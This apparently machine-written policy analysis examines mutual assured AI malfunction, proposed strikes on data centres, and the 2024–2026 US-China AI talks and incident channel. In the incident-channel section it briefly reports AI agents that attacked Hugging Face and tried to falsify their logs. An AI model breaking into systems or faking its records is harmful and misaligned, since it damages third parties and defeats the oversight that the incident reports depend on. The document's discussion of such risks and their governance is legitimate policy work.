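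Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that strikes could also hit the energy supply that training depends on. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge for an attack, MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

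For the threat to work, rivals must be able to detect a dangerous project and disable it. They must also be willing to threaten to do so, and the other side must believe them. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

#### Can rivals see it?

The paper's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs its successors without human researchers. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that crossing this line involves no single clear event comparable to a missile launch. AI takes over research gradually, so each step looks too small to justify an attack. A state might also hide its data centres, and even when a project is visible, rivals may not be able to tell how capable its models are.

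MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, who also co-wrote the draft treaty, adds that developers themselves can't predict what a new model will do, and that its abilities can grow after training. A foreign spy service would know even less. Abecassis also argues that the paper's reasoning is circular, because it suggests that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but they need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. And if a recursion took only days or weeks, rivals might notice it too late.

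Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Rivals could clarify their limits through regular talks and use a small act of sabotage to signal that a project had gone too far.

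The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. Everyone would know at once if a cyberattack blacked out half a country, but outsiders can't see how much of a laboratory's research is done by AI. A vague threat can deter an obvious act much more easily than an act that the accuser has to infer.

#### Can they disable it?

Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are easy targets. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground. Security at most laboratories is "remarkably lax", and a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Protecting against these threats would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

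The critics accept that sabotage is possible but doubt it would stop a determined state. According to MIRI, developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to a saved copy. The best-known attack of this kind is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips differ in design and belong to different organisations, and an owner can cut the power to stop an attack from spreading.

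An attack that destroyed 11% of a million chips would lengthen the 12-day run by about a day and a half. Saboteurs would have to disable about 97% of the chips to stretch it to a year. Corrupting the training code could do more damage than breaking hardware, but only until someone discovered the corruption.

Abecassis also reports that in two series of tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not yet seen sabotage, or even military strikes, halt development. He calls this a limited sample, and the players faced no real consequences. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state can rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

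Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Repeated sabotage would slow a project, push it towards less risky methods, and force the rival to spend heavily on protection. This is a fair argument for using sabotage to buy time, but a much weaker one for relying on it to enforce a halt, because a project that only slows down will eventually finish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether states could keep repeating their attacks, and whether governments would develop the methods for them quickly enough.

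#### Would they threaten it?

A government will threaten an attack only if it thinks the danger justifies one. Wildeford and Delaney point out that people now see training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. A government would have to be very confident that superintelligence was coming and would be decisive. It might well wait if the leading country stayed only months ahead, or if the follower could steal the finished model. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar point about the need for shared beliefs, and warns that in any such standoff someone may not hold them.

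Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials learn more. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Spy agencies and military hackers already routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, so they would not need to believe in superintelligence to be ready. But the order to attack a nuclear power would have to come from a head of government, who would need to believe in superintelligence to give it.

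Analysts also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this description and reply that it fits the bid for dominance better, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Each government would presumably use whichever description suited it.

#### Would the other side believe it?

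Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as saying that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might guess this and call their bluff. The United States could also resist openly by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its data centres and concealing how advanced its models were. Wildeford and Delaney call this approach risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

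Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic problem. A state loses its project whether it gives in or refuses and is attacked, so it may as well refuse. If success is worth 100 and a failed project wastes 5, then by the same arithmetic as for cheating on a treaty, the state does better by racing unless sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time.

MIRI draws the same conclusion from deterrence theory, which distinguishes threats to make an action fail from threats to punish it. If sabotage can't guarantee that an AI project fails, the attacker has to threaten punishment beyond the project. Strategists usually consider such threats less stable and more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state wouldn't race regardless of the consequences if it expected increasingly harsh responses, and that a state that did would reveal its hostile intentions. They seem to accept that the milder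 responses alone may not be enough.

Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence that many critics make. They argue that MAIM doesn't need an attacker to survive a first strike, or the victim to know who sabotaged its project, because the project fails either way. Sabotage can do damage without being traced, but it warns the victim only if the victim recognizes it as sabotage. If a laboratory mistook it for a software fault, it would repair the fault and carry on.

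#### MAIM as a way to enforce a halt

The two sides of this debate partly agree. Hendrycks and Khoja say that more stable versions of MAIM would include verification, and that rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop violations. Abecassis accepts that states won't tolerate unlimited AI development. He would move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which satellites can see and attackers can find. Article XII of the MIRI draft does roughly this by attaching the threat of sabotage to a limit on computation.

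Drawing the line earlier solves much of the visibility problem and gives everyone more time. But it also requires a state to risk war over a building that has not yet produced anything dangerous, which makes the threat harder to believe. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a long period of mutual threats could also increase the chance of AI systems with harmful goals and concentrate power in a few hands, though it says that an open race would raise the risk of escalation.

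### Strikes on data centres

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known call for military enforcement. In a 2023 TIME article, he asked for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it.

His critics often shortened this to a call for bombing data centres. He proposed that governments carry out the strike, under an agreement that did not yet exist. He did not propose using nuclear weapons or attacking the data centres of the time, which broke no agreement, and he did not call on private citizens to use violence. But in the same article, he argued that governments should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Anyone who is certain that superintelligence would kill everyone can defend that position, but people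 who think the risk is 10% or 20% have to weigh it against the risk of nuclear war.

Suppose a forbidden project has a 15% chance of ending in a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, the intelligence about it is 80% likely to be right, and a strike has a 50% chance of stopping it for good. The strike then reduces the risk of that catastrophe by 6 percentage points (0.15 × 0.8 × 0.5), so it makes the world safer only if it has less than a 6% chance of starting a nuclear war. That could be true of a strike on a small state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally, but nobody could be confident it was true of a strike on the United States or China.

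The precedents Scher and colleagues cite for military strikes are inconclusive. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 to reduce its ability to make weapons of mass destruction, but neither Iraq nor Iran, which was struck in 2025, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. After the strikes, Iran stopped cooperating with inspectors. A country whose data centre was struck might do the same and move its surviving chips to undeclared buildings.

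The target could also mistake the sudden loss of a data centre, even to a cyberattack, for the start of a larger attack, because some data centres run military systems as well as commercial ones. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They expect that a nuclear power with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

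## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The MIRI draft would penalise countries for breaking their promises, but the United States and China have not promised to limit AI development. They have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and American officials expect the two sides to compare how they test new models. The warnings would come after something had gone wrong. Comparing tests could help both governments recognise a dangerous model, but each would still be free to build one.

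### The first talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that the Americans complained about "the misuse of AI" by China and others, while the Chinese objected to "restrictions and pressure". China also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules on AI, according to its foreign ministry's account in *陸美首次AI對話5／14日內瓦舉行* (工商時報).

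The two delegations may have been mismatched, though probably not completely. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes American technical experts meeting Chinese political and foreign policy officials. But China's foreign ministry also lists the country's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator among the participants.

In November 2024, two months before Joe Biden left office, he and Xi Jinping met in Lima. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China's official summary included the same point, and KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never stated this position before.

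This promise was easy to make because neither side had much reason to let a computer launch its nuclear weapons. It covered only one use of AI, and the published wording included no way to check compliance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 talks, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by then. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next American president, which the same paper attributes mainly to how the dialogue was staffed.

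### What the two governments wrote in September

Talks resumed in September 2026 under different leadership. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the first session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The session took place during trade negotiations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Attaching the AI talks to trade negotiations gives them powerful sponsors who meet often. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could also stop the AI talks, much as disputes over Taiwan and trade stopped the strategic talks in 2024.

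Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their governments published the results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides agree on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
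| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese accounts list practically the same commitments but use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the technology sound fake, and the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Chinese text kept "AI".

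The White House uses "superintelligence" to mean all AI, which could cause trouble in a later negotiation. Researchers who want a halt would ban superintelligence and keep ordinary AI, but under the White House's usage the same ban would include chatbots. Negotiators would need to define what is banned in another way, such as by a compute threshold.

Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. It also isn't clear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither passage mentions slowing AI development, although according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda.

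### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

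The United States expected the part about testing, but the two countries had not agreed on a text for it. Testing models before release would also leave an important part of the problem unaddressed, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not released.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, points out that no written statement from the meeting includes this agreement.

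China has confirmed only a more general statement. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

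Bessent's version is also vague. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve the whole operation. If one approval is enough, a commander could approve a thousand strikes chosen by a machine and still comply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

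Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that it needs clearly defined limits. He says the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and he expects that without such limits, commanders under wartime pressure would come to rely on its recommendations. The American military is moving in the same direction. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) notes that it announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

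Even a written and detailed version of this understanding would do little to support a halt, because it concerns who may order an attack. A country could comply fully while training larger models every month.

The follow-up session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the two sides met that day or what they agreed. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

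### What an incident channel needs

If an AI agent built by an American laboratory broke into the computers of a Chinese power company, Beijing would want to know at once whether it was an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who sees no clear way for Washington to reassure Beijing in such a case. The channel is meant to give Washington a way to do so.

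A government can pass on a warning only if it knows about the incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal rule of this kind. California and New York require companies to report incidents, but those reports go to the states.

In July, OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents nine days after the attack began. California's law would then have given the company another 15 days to report the incident, if the law had covered it. A foreign government relying on that report could have waited 24 days for a warning, plus however long American officials took to pass it on. New York's 72-hour deadline would have shortened the 24 days to 12.

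The victim will often notice first, as Hugging Face did. The channel would therefore need to carry questions as well as warnings, so that a government under attack could ask whether the agents came from the other country. Asking would only be useful if the other government had the power to make its laboratories check their logs and answer quickly.

The two sides also have to agree on what triggers a message. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the Hugging Face breach had spread from one country to the other, it would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce so many messages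 that officials might stop reading them carefully, while a high one could exclude the near misses that both sides would learn most from.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If either affected nuclear command systems, she thinks both leaders should be told quickly. Most other messages would go to specialists. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at the two countries' existing AI safety bodies. Ten days before the next session was due, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

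Protecting sensitive information may be the hardest part of running the channel. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how well it protects this information. A warning might reveal what an unreleased model can do or describe an unpatched software flaw. The sender could leave out most of this and report only when the incident began, which systems it affected and how to block it.

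A short message would be hard to verify, though, and a government could describe a deliberate attack as an accident. The recipient would want evidence, most obviously logs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their logs, according to VOA's summary of a Reuters report. The recipient would therefore have to take an assurance that no attack was intended partly on trust, and the two countries have little trust in each other.

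Under a halt, the two governments could use the same channel to handle ambiguous breaches. To meet the MIRI draft's deadlines for answering a complaint, each government would need an office that already knows whom to call at each laboratory.

### Trump's reasons for not slowing down

Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down is that the United States is ahead. After the September summit, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He thought this lead was why others wanted to stop American progress. He also ruled out opening up American AI to China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

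Trump put the US lead over China at a year or a year and a half, and said some people thought it was two. Outside estimates are closer to half a year. If Trump were right, the United States would have more room to slow down safely than most analysts think. Amodei would use a lead to do that. Trump draws the opposite conclusion because he believes, as he told reporters after Shenzhen, that "whoever wins SI wins."

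He has also dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China, according to ChinaTechNews. VOA quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and he told Fox News that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". All of these objections would apply to a treaty that put American data centres under international inspection.

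He has softened his position somewhat since September. After Shenzhen he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Neither phrase describes a limit on development, and he has not explained what the regulations would require.

Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", in which the United States "must stay ahead". He also argued that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, and that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence. He left out the summer's best-documented attack, which American agents carried out. His argument also shows how safety worries can become a reason to develop AI faster.

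### What Beijing objects to and what it proposes

Beijing mostly complains about American restrictions. In Lima, Xi criticised the policy of "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few key technologies. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) claimed that Washington had asked for the 2026 talks because it feared losing the race, and predicted that more controls would only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. ChinaTechNews reports that China's leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" that served American interests. Each government has therefore suspected that the other's talk of slowing down was a trick.

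China favours international rules, and argued in Geneva in 2024 that the UN should take the lead in making them. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in poorer regions. The United States has shown much less interest in working through the UN. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a UN dialogue on AI to which Washington sent only working-level representatives. In the written submissions, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN process led by governments might therefore spend more time on spreading AI than on restraining it.

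The most detailed Chinese agenda for the November session is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster. People involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that September had left too little time for specifics. They wanted the two sides to define which risks count as major and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They also wanted rules on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and some consequence for failing to report. 玉渊谭天 also argues that China should take a full part in discussions of AI and that more countries should have a voice.

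This agenda goes further than the published September texts, especially on penalties for silence, but it contains no limit on training, chips or automated research. Xi's statements are about preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control, and a government can support both while building AI as fast as it can. China may have a different position in private, but it has not publicly offered to stop anything, even if the United States stops too.

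### Proposed next steps

In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because incident warnings only help afterwards. This would move the talks from comparing tests to requiring them, though a laboratory could still train the system and use it internally.

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress proposed that the September agenda include pacing AI development, along with a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research. The two governments agreed on a place to discuss such concerns but published nothing about pacing.

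IFP proposes that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing very fast growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. CAISI would write American guidelines, and countries with national AI institutes would also work together on guidelines and verification. IFP says this would keep cooperation possible without requiring either government to decide now whether to slow down. It also wants American intelligence agencies to learn to monitor foreign computing power independently, which would be useful if cooperation failed.

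The same plan calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, to extend the American lead. Beijing would see its two halves as contradictory. So far, though, controls and talks have coexisted. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi. On 24 November, three days before the next AI session was due, Caixin reported that Washington had put several Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, including one linked to Alibaba. China may tolerate this while the talks require little of it. It would have a stronger case for refusing if the United States wanted inspectors in Chinese data centres.

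The MIRI draft describes a finished treaty, but an appendix sets out a staged path to it. Staging makes sense because some parts of a halt need much more trust than others. One possible order follows, from least to most demanding.

| Step | What a halt would gain | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Offices that can reach each other quickly | Agreed in principle, without public details |
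| Comparing tests of models | Shared ways to measure what models can do | Bessent expects it |
| Common definitions of severe risk | Wording for a threshold | Proposed on the Chinese side |
| Joint trials of verification equipment | Error rates that both sides believe | IFP proposes preparing verification measures |
| Exchange of chip records | A baseline for finding hidden chips | No public sign of it |
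| Limit on training | The halt itself | Neither government has accepted it |

Exchanging chip records would require more openness than most of the earlier steps, but the records become less useful with every month of delay. Each government could collect its own now and decide later whether to exchange them.

A staged approach also needs conditions for moving to the next stage, or it may stall at the first for years. For example, the two sides could agree to start joint trials once the channel had handled a few real incidents, and to discuss a training limit once equipment had detected a set share of hidden training runs in those trials. They have published no such conditions.

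### Whether small steps lead to a halt

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to make concessions. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence and understand the risks. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", though he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he believes the United States has a large lead.

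Others expect little from talks but see some use in them. Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Some Chinese experts have similar views. One, quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China, calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety evaluation and joint exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency.

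The record gives limited reason to hope that one step will lead to another. The Lima promise on nuclear weapons led to nothing further for almost two years, and the dialogue that preceded it collapsed. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting extends the same principle to more weapons, so the idea has at least survived a change of president. But both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, so broadening them would not bring the governments closer to limiting what laboratories build.

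Small steps could also take the place of a halt. A president under pressure to act can point to the hotline instead, and a working hotline may make racing feel safer than it is. The strongest reply is that refusing the small steps would not produce a halt either, since neither government wants one. The hotline also requires little of either government, and it could prevent a crisis over a runaway AI agent whether or not a halt follows.

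Time is the more serious problem. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI to do all of their research by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR in which AI does more than 99% of research tasks by 2032. If the dialogue met every three months, it would have eight sessions in 2027 and 2028. Spending half of them on defining an incident would leave only four for everything else.

The best use of the early sessions is probably a joint trial of verification equipment, modelled on the American and Soviet nuclear tests of 1988. Trump could accept it without slowing AI development or sharing a model. China would help design the equipment, which would partly address its complaint about rules made in Washington. The 1988 tests took about nine months. If the two countries agreed to a trial at the Miami summit and it moved as fast, the first results would come by September 2027.
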